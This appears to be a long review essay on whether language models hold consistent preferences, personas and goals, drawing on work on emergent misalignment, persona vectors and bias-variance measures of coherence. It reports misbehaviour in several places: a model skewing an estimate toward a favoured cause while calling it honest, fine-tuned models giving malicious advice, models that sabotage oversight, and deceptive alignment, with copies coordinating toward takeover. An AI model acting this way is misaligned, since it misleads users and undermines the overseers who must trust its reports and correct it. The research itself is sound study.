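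Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely produces the apparent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for another explanation, in which a model denies a bias when asked about it directly but still shows it across many choices. Training could teach a model to give the neutral answer without removing the bias. Results from the two formats alone can't settle which explanation is right, because either format could be the misleading one.

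Forced choice also makes it hard to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders did make the fitted utilities more accurate.

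But an agent with a gap, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, might also pick whichever comes first. Only a slight change in the sum could distinguish a gap from a tie, and changes of several thousand dollars are too large. A fitted utility function treats such gaps as ties.

Khan and colleagues also found that models' answers depended on details of presentation. They gave five models 180 survey questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for either a number or the full text. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation of people's answers across countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking for a reason before a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

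This may be compatible with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues reported. A correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a $10 gift, so it can remain high while many close comparisons change.

### Tests with closer comparisons

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, examined close comparisons by improving or worsening one option in steps. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. For example, a vaccine that protects people for five years might have a worse version that lasts one year and a better one that lasts for life. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair.

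If a model prefers a vaccine that protects for five years to a new hospital, it should also prefer one that protects for life to the hospital. Ajayi and colleagues counted a series of seven versions as consistent only if the model picked each better version at least as often as any worse one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the series were consistent, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%.

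When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The failures therefore produce circular preferences, in which a model prefers the lifelong vaccine to the five-year one and the five-year one to the hospital, but the hospital to the lifelong vaccine.

The pass rate makes the models look less orderly than they are, because one small dip fails a whole series. Seven different numbers in random order would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing. The closest series without dips fitted the models' choices well. The measure also favours decisive models, since a model that picks the hospital over every version of the vaccine passes automatically.

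*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models rank seven moral principles, including physical care, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two violations and asked which was worse. The researchers grouped the violations into six levels of severity and presented each group in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

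In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model favoured fitted a single ranking. Chance would produce far fewer, since only about one in 400 of the possible patterns of choice between seven principles (5,040 of 2²¹) fits a ranking. But the preferences were often weak. The model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only eight sets.

A model might also switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Only 13 sets fitted this explanation. Suppose a model judges cruelty worse than betrayal 90% of the time, and betrayal worse than desecration 90% of the time. If it uses one of its rankings for each judgment, it must judge cruelty worse than desecration at least 80% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, its choices could fit a single ranking with errors, but not a mixture of rankings.

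Changing the order of presentation had a larger effect. It altered the ranking, or the pattern of violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For example, Grok ranked violations of physical care worst of the seven in one order and second least bad in the other.

Averaging hid these changes. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. If a model judges betrayal worse than desecration 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, the average of 60% puts betrayal first, although the model favours that answer in only one order. Mazeika and colleagues average in a similar way. This is reasonable if order only adds noise to a fixed preference, but if order determines the answer,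 averaging can make a model appear to have a ranking.

### Tests with prices and investments

An agent can rank options consistently without being consistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways.

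Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $450 for another. If the flights cost $300 and $320, the traveller gains $100 from the first and $130 from the second. When asked how much the price of the second could rise before the traveller stopped preferring it, the model should therefore answer $30. Ford and colleagues checked whether any assignment of dollar values could reproduce the average answers to both kinds of question.

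No model passed in all nine combinations of item type and customer, and five of the six failed in every one. The best-fitting values left an average error of 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The models' answers were inconsistent about amounts much more often than about which offer was better. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so the errors show inconsistent judgement but not necessarily inconsistent aims.

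Buchanan and Foster found a similar contrast in investment choices. They asked 12 models, none using extended reasoning, to choose between portfolios with different expected returns and risks. Every model scored perfectly on choosing a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

The models did much worse when offered a third, plainly inferior portfolio alongside the first two. If a model picks portfolio A over B by 73 to 27, adding an option that nobody should want ought to leave that ratio unchanged. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it differs from the independence axiom of expected utility. Scores on it ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The models usually ranked the original two portfolios in the same order, but the strength of the preference changed. This is a further reason to distrust precise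 exchange rates between lives, which depend on the size of fitted utilities as well as their order.

### Why the results differ

All these studies concern consistency, but they disagree about which choices should match.

| Study | What counts as the same preference | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The same pair, averaged over both orders | Circular choices |
| Khan and colleagues | The same question in a different format | A different answer |
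| Ajayi and colleagues | The same comparison after one option improves | Any fall in how often the model picks that option |
| Wasson and colleagues | The same principles within one set and order | Choices that fit no ranking |
| Ford and colleagues | The same difference in value, reached by two kinds of question | Average answers that no set of values reproduces |
| Buchanan and Foster | The same two portfolios, with or without a worse third | A change in their relative odds |

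How often an agent's choices form a circle also depends on how far apart it values the options. If an agent follows the logistic rule, values three options at 0, 3 and 6, and chooses once between each pair, its choices form a circle less than 0.5% of the time. With utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the ranking is the same, but a circle appears about 21% of the time. Outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are often far apart in value, while successive versions of a vaccine are close together. One model could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

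This example also complicates the finding that preferences become more consistent with scale. Multiplying the utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 by six changes no ranking but removes almost all the circular preferences. Larger models may be more consistent partly because they express a similar ranking with less noise. Buchanan and Foster found that the larger of two Qwen 3 models responded about twice as strongly to a given difference in value. The larger model scored slightly higher on transitivity (0.983 against 0.957) but much lower when a third portfolio appeared (0.322 against 0.644).

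Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. Without reasoning, the pass rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family rose from 25.3% for the smallest version to 54.1% for the middle one, then fell to 41.3% for the largest. These versions may differ in training as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Mazeika and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, including very small models. Both results could be correct if consistency improves greatly with size at first and then depends more on training.

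Reasoning before answering helped more reliably, raising the pass rates of the three GPT-5.4 models to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning models complied better with the four axioms of expected utility. But GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning. For the GPT-5.4 models, reasoning also reduced the share of series in which choices clearly responded to the improvements, so some of the gain in pass rates may reflect firmer preferences for one side of a comparison.

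Reasoning helped least on some of the subjects where models' choices were most inconsistent. For the largest GPT-5.4 model, reasoning raised the pass rate from 56% to 90% on questions about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, a model could have firm preferences about some subjects and no real preferences about others.

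### How models compare with people

People also choose inconsistently, so a failed test does not show that a system has no preferences. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that every model tested picked a premium product more often when a cue suggested the purchase was for pleasure than when it suggested practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product with the pleasure cue. People show effects in the same direction, but the sizes can differ. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest effect on the models, although similar changes substantially affect people's choices.

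Models can also be more regular than people. Tak and colleagues found that a small Qwen 3 model with reasoning enabled followed expected value closely when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. It showed little of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more than equal gains. But when a prompt told it to feel fear, it never gambled. Emotional prompts lowered its scores on the axioms only modestly, so a model's preferences can be fairly consistent within each setting but change between settings.

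For moral choices, Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's judgements were largely transitive, though other studies have found that wording and order can reverse them. The models' averaged rankings resembled the typical person's, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, but the resemblance mostly disappeared within individual sets. Ford and colleagues did not test people, and say that models and people would have to answer the same questions before anyone could tell which group is less consistent.

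### From preferences to behaviour

A consistent ranking matters to the risk argument only if it guides what a system does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking extends beyond "A" or "B" answers, but the models were still stating preferences rather than acting on them.

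Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, covering policies and the lives of different animals, nationalities and religious groups. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Other language models judged the work without being shown the promised outcome.

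Work that models produced for a high-utility prize beat work for a low-utility prize 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so any average effect was small. Offering a highly preferred prize did no better than offering none. The models could write better when prompted, since work produced after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Calling the models "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

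The result does not show that outcomes never affect a model's work. When the prize was a harmful cause, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no specified prize. In three of the four subject areas, both the high and low prizes involved saving lives, and a model might reliably choose one group over another without writing a better essay when that group is the prize. In an online discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, a commenter noted that it is hard to keep an essay task realistic when lives are at stake. The reply was that more realism must be balanced against the risk of revealing what the researchers want.

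Other evidence is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the final round of economic games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves.

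Some of these gaps may come from the way they are measured. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) warns that studies comparing stated values with choices rely heavily on forced choice, which mixes genuine preferences with other influences.

The strongest evidence that preferences do affect behaviour comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised the figure repeatedly until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. Its reasoning described the estimates as honest.

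Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked activities they had rated highly in a separate conversation. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's result.

The tasks differ in how directly the model can bring about the outcome. Changing an estimate sends the money to the good cause at once, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. The giraffe question also contrasts good with bad, while most of Zhou and Ackerman's prizes were different kinds of good causes. So models may act on strong moral contrasts but not on every difference in a fitted ranking.

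Carlsmith's argument depends on a system that plans to bring about what it prefers, which requires much more than a bias in a single answer. Betley and colleagues do not claim that the models pursue these values in other contexts. But a developer who took inconsistent questionnaire answers as evidence of safety could miss a value that consistently affects a model's advice.

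## Experiments on personas

Some of the inconsistency in models' choices might come from a model speaking as different characters, or personas. Two personas could each have a firm ranking of outcomes, yet their pooled answers would contain contradictions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict how they will behave.

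### Characters in a text predictor

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many people, so it has to imitate all of them. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus described such models as simulators, which can play a wide range of characters. In 2023 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described what chatbots do as role-play. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that this picture can seem to leave no agent at all, because the model is very unlike an individual and its characters are short-lived.

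In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give later training a larger role. They had a Claude model that had only been pretrained continue a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what David wants. After pretraining, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and Marks and colleagues argue that this refines another character, the Assistant. Chatbot users mostly interact with that character.

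The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If *c* is a possible character, *x* a prompt and *y* the reply that training reinforces, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is well-meaning and 2% that it is malicious. A well-meaning programmer would slip an unrequested security flaw into 1% of replies, and a malicious one into 50%. One training example with such a flaw raises the probability of malice from 2% to about 51%, and a second raises it to 98%.

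This would explain some odd results. After researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned to talk like the good Terminator from the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

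The Terminator case also shows why Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is a single persona that stays the same across contexts. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows that range further. For example, a prompt containing many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant obeys everyone.

### Where a goal would reside

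If a chatbot pursues a goal, the goal might belong to the character or to something behind it. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, including these:

- Shoggoth: the underlying model, nicknamed after a fictional monster, has alien goals of its own. It wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.
- Router: training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. A model rewarded for holding users' attention might keep switching characters until one succeeds, although no character has that aim.
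- Operating system: the model is like a computer running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals.

On the shoggoth view, one goal could lie behind every conversation, as the usual story of deceptive alignment requires. On the operating-system view, a goal lasts only as long as the character that holds it, but if the same character appears in every conversation, so does its goal. Even with no memory of earlier conversations, the system could then do lasting harm by leaving notes for later ones.

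Marks and colleagues looked for preferences in text outside the Assistant's own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide which of two tasks it gets. Heads meant a dice problem, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with other tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, it still favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the model usually gave each side about 50%.

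The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. A shoggoth with those preferences would produce this result, but so would an operating system in which one character's traits leak into others. Other evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file. Outside chats, they typically see no more sign of coherent goals in chat-trained models than in models that have only been pretrained.

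More training could change this. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman play at Go in a network trained on no text, so a system can pursue an objective without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning might create goals outside any persona, though they did not find that their account became less useful in 2025. In the online discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter expected the Assistant to change until it no longer resembled any character in the pretraining text. The distinction between the character's goals and the model's would then mean little.

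### How well assigned characters hold

Users and developers often assign a model a character in the prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how long such characters last. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added test questions there.

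The models kept to their assigned characters less as the conversations went on. Another language model, used as a judge, rated their answers as fitting the character's knowledge and style less and less, especially after ordinary requests. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved towards those they gave with no character assigned. At first, models with a character also obeyed harmful requests more often than the same models without one, but this difference shrank over the conversations. The conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the instruction to play the character was still in their input.

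A goal that reaches a system only through an assigned character may therefore weaken during a long task. But the models returned to a default character rather than becoming erratic, which suggests that the default is more stable than its replacements. The researchers also gave the instruction only once, at the start of conversations of up to 110,000 tokens (word fragments), while software that runs an agent could repeat it at every step.

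In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one detail about a character affects a model's answers. They varied 57 attributes, such as gender and tolerance for risk, and tested seven small open models before and after fine-tuning. They compared pairs of prompts that contained the same question but differed in one attribute, and defined the effect as the change in ln(P(A) / P(B)), where A and B are the possible answers. If a model picks A 73% of the time as someone who likes risk and 50% of the time as someone cautious, the effect is about 1.

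Fine-tuning the model OLMo-3 strengthened most effects of persona attributes but weakened those of gender. Zhou and colleagues used 181 questions to estimate a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task, then used the multipliers to predict effects on 45 new questions. These predictions scored 3.1 points higher than predictions from a single multiplier for all effects, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 100. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the effects in a regular way that held for new questions.

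The pattern rarely carried over to other models. When Zhou and colleagues applied one model's multipliers to another and adjusted only their overall strength, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. This is weak evidence against unity, since two people can each have a stable character and still differ. The results of rewording the prompt matter more as evidence, because the model stays the same. In all six models they tested with new wording, multipliers fitted to that wording predicted better than the old ones. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm to the old multipliers' accuracy.

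An assigned persona might also change answers that it shouldn't affect, such as a religious persona's answers to mathematics questions. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five small models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 personas. It used 48 settings, which combined four ways of describing the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three levels of randomness. The largest model's accuracy differed by only 1.6 percentage points, on average, between two settings. Yet of the questions that it answered correctly in at least one setting, it got 53% wrong in at least one other.

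That figure is less alarming than it looks, because even if each answer had only an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 38% of questions would be answered wrong at least once in 48 attempts (1 − 0.99⁴⁸). The result also does not show that the personas caused the instability. The experiment varied the format and randomness while a model played a character, and the same changes might disturb a model with no assigned character. Claims about personas are still hard to trust, because which persona did best depended on the settings.

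Other work suggests that an assigned persona influences a model less than the rest of the prompt does. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that the story around a task explains several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona does. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked models 101 questions from an international survey of values. The models either answered as a person from a given country or predicted how such a person would answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.073 closer to those of real respondents when it predicted and 0.031 closer when it answered as the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved 0.019 closer in both cases.

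If playing a character meant only predicting what that character would say, the two methods should give the same result. One explanation for GPT-5.4's result is that some of its default character remains when it plays someone else.

### Measuring character inside a model

Questionnaires and role-play record only what a model writes. Researchers can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. To find the numbers that go with a trait such as malice, they collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

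v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations in replies that show a trait and its average activations in other replies. If the activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 1) in malicious replies and (2, 1) in others, the vector would be (3, 0), and only the first number would vary with the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can add a multiple of this vector to the activations to strengthen a trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait, without retraining the model. They can also use the vector to monitor the trait. Marks and colleagues report that prompts and training shift a model along the same vectors, which suggests that both select among characters that the model can already represent.

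In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 275 characters, ranging from consultants to ghosts. They had three open models play the characters and collected 1,200 answers for each character. They then looked for the dimension along which the characters' average activations differed most. In all three models, fantastical or dramatic characters such as bards lay towards one end of that dimension, and professional ones such as reviewers lay towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end.

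To measure directly how close a model is to its default character, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average for the other characters from the average for the Assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model along it changed how the model described itself. When they told Qwen 3 to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, but when they pushed it away from the Assistant, it replied that it was born in São Paulo.

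The same direction already affects models that have only been pretrained. Pushing them towards the Assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This fits the idea that later training selects and adapts a character the model learned from human writing. However, the main dimension depends partly on which characters the researchers include, just as the factors in benchmark scores depend on which tests are included. The dimensions that Lu and colleagues found also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

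Lu and colleagues also found that models can drift from the default character without anyone attacking it. They ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. The character therefore seems to be reselected at each turn.

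Distance from the Assistant persona makes harmful answers more likely, but it does not measure malice. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations near the Assistant's usual range, harmful answers to prompts that assigned a dangerous character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. They say current training tethers models only loosely to the Assistant, their default character.

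### From a narrow fault to broad misconduct

Training can also replace the default character with a worse one. Before *Value Leakage*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic and alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational, which meant that writing it no longer implied bad character.

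*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples for each subject, then asked it 44 questions designed to reveal malice. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model, even though the only training signal was a higher score for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues infer that training can easily produce broad misconduct, perhaps because the model already represents it.

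To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They examined the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after the bad training. They added each one to the original GPT-4o and subtracted it from the misaligned models. The feature with the strongest effect is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

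OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports a counterpart feature that is most active where the Assistant begins to speak. Training on bad advice weakened it, and restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web pages for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

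These experiments support the view that values come in bundles, but they do not reveal a single evil character. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Several of the ten most influential features concerned sarcasm, and no model's pattern of misconduct matched that of any one feature. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, which is closer to how developers train models, showed no broad malice, although they did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often.

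A commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless, so the theory would also have fitted a model that learned to write it and stayed friendly. The reply was that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which looks malicious. The commenter answered that careless programmers make such mistakes every day, but conceded that the archaic bird names were harder to dismiss.

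Examples of such code are evidence of malice only if malicious programmers produce it more often than careless ones do. If they do, thousands of examples can overcome a low starting probability of malice, so the number of careless programmers, which determines that starting probability, matters less than this exchange implies. Nobody in the exchange had measured how often each group produces such code, so the commenter's request for predictions made in advance is fair.

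The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A coherent agent with a bad goal would have reason to protect that goal from retraining, but this model had no chance to do so because the researchers adjusted its weights directly. The tests consisted of questions, so they show that a model expresses a wish for power, not that it would make a sustained effort to gain it.

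Good values can spread in a similar way. Minder and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents. Some models were trained on these reflections throughout pretraining and others only near the end. All then received the same assistant training. In dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the models trained on them from the start chose risky, misaligned actions less often. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one, but it shrank when the later training did not match the character established in pretraining.

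The findings on variability and unity are compatible because they mostly concern characters with different origins. Some characters, such as HAL 9000 or a cautious investor, come from a line in the prompt and fade or change when the wording changes. Training builds the default Assistant and the malicious characters into the weights, so they can reappear in conversations that never mention them. Training is therefore a better place than role-play to look for a goal that persists across prompts. But even trained characters depend on the setting, as the models' drift in emotional conversations shows.

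### What counts as one agent

Whether a model contains one agent, many or none depends partly on how one counts. Beckmann and Butlin review four candidates:

- The model: the weights and the structure of the network, which every conversation shares. Its behaviour varies so much between conversations that few beliefs or desires fit all of it.
- The physical instance: the hardware that runs the model. But successive steps of one conversation may run in different cities, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.
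- The virtual instance: the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever the hardware.
- The thread: the whole conversation, even if the company switches to another model halfway through.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting mind. They reply that the model also reuses the results of its earlier internal processing. When Llama 3 70B produces the 101st word fragment, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

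This shows that a conversation has a rich internal state, but not that the state contains a goal. The weights and the transcript determine that state, so anyone who has both can recreate it. An agent of this kind would be easy to copy or resume, so ending the conversation would do little to stop it from persisting.

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for what counts as a mind, a persona within a virtual instance and a persona of the model. Suppose a chatbot begins a conversation as a helpful assistant and ends it as a mystic. If the mind is the virtual instance, one mind has changed its character. If the mind is a persona within that instance, there may have been two. And if a persona of the model is one mind, a malicious character that appears in a thousand conversations could count as a single agent.

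The argument that AI could take over does not depend on whether a thousand copies count as one mind or a thousand. Either way, copies with the same aim could work towards it, as members of a political party do, provided that they could leave work for one another. Sharing a character is not enough, because the copies would be rivals if each wanted power for itself.

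## Repeated runs and long tasks

Copies of a model can work towards a common aim only if the model pursues the same goal in separate runs, and it can complete a large project in one run only if it keeps to one goal throughout. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that greater intelligence makes both kinds of consistency less likely. According to his "hot mess" theory, the more intelligent an entity is, the less its behaviour fits any single goal.

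He tested this with a small survey. Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six other people ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey measured opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence. The instructions may have caused the disagreement, because raters were asked to judge both how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A large company may do badly on the first criterion because it pursues many goals, even if it pursues them all well. Sohl-Dickstein also warned that people may mistake plans they don't understand for incoherence. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone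 but seem less so because more of its behaviour puzzles observers.

He conceded that a less coherent entity might be more effective. If effectiveness is roughly capability multiplied by the share of it that serves the objective, an entity with a capability of 10 and a share of 90% scores 9, while a less coherent one with a capability of 100 and a share of 30% scores 30.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

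Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They ran models on the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

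Error incoherence = Variance / Error

An error incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means all its error comes from variation between runs. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and the program passes a test in 70% of the runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7. The squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and error incoherence is 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21), or 70%.

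Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being disconnected. On all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

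Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues read as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But the networks saw only correct examples, so the experiment could not show what happens when training rewards the wrong objective.

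Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent can't repeat an action such as sending an email or deleting a file and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable, unintended goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still expect trouble from systems that coherently pursue a badly chosen goal developers trained into them.

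### What the measure leaves out

Critics replied that error incoherence is not coherence in the sense that risk arguments use. Suppose a larger model replaces a smaller one, and the errors change as follows:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60% |

The larger model's total error is seven eighths lower, and its results vary less between runs. Its error incoherence rose only because its bias fell even faster than this variation did. An agent that improved in this way would be better at carrying out a plan, including a harmful one. By contrast, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error incoherence of 0, which counts as perfectly coherent.

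The measure also counts all variation as error, although some variation serves a goal. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because opponents would exploit a fixed pattern. A system that hid a bad goal by behaving well in tests would show no bias until it acted on that goal. One of the paper's authors replied that such a system fits the framework, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true over the system's whole lifetime, but a developer has to judge the system from its behaviour in tests.

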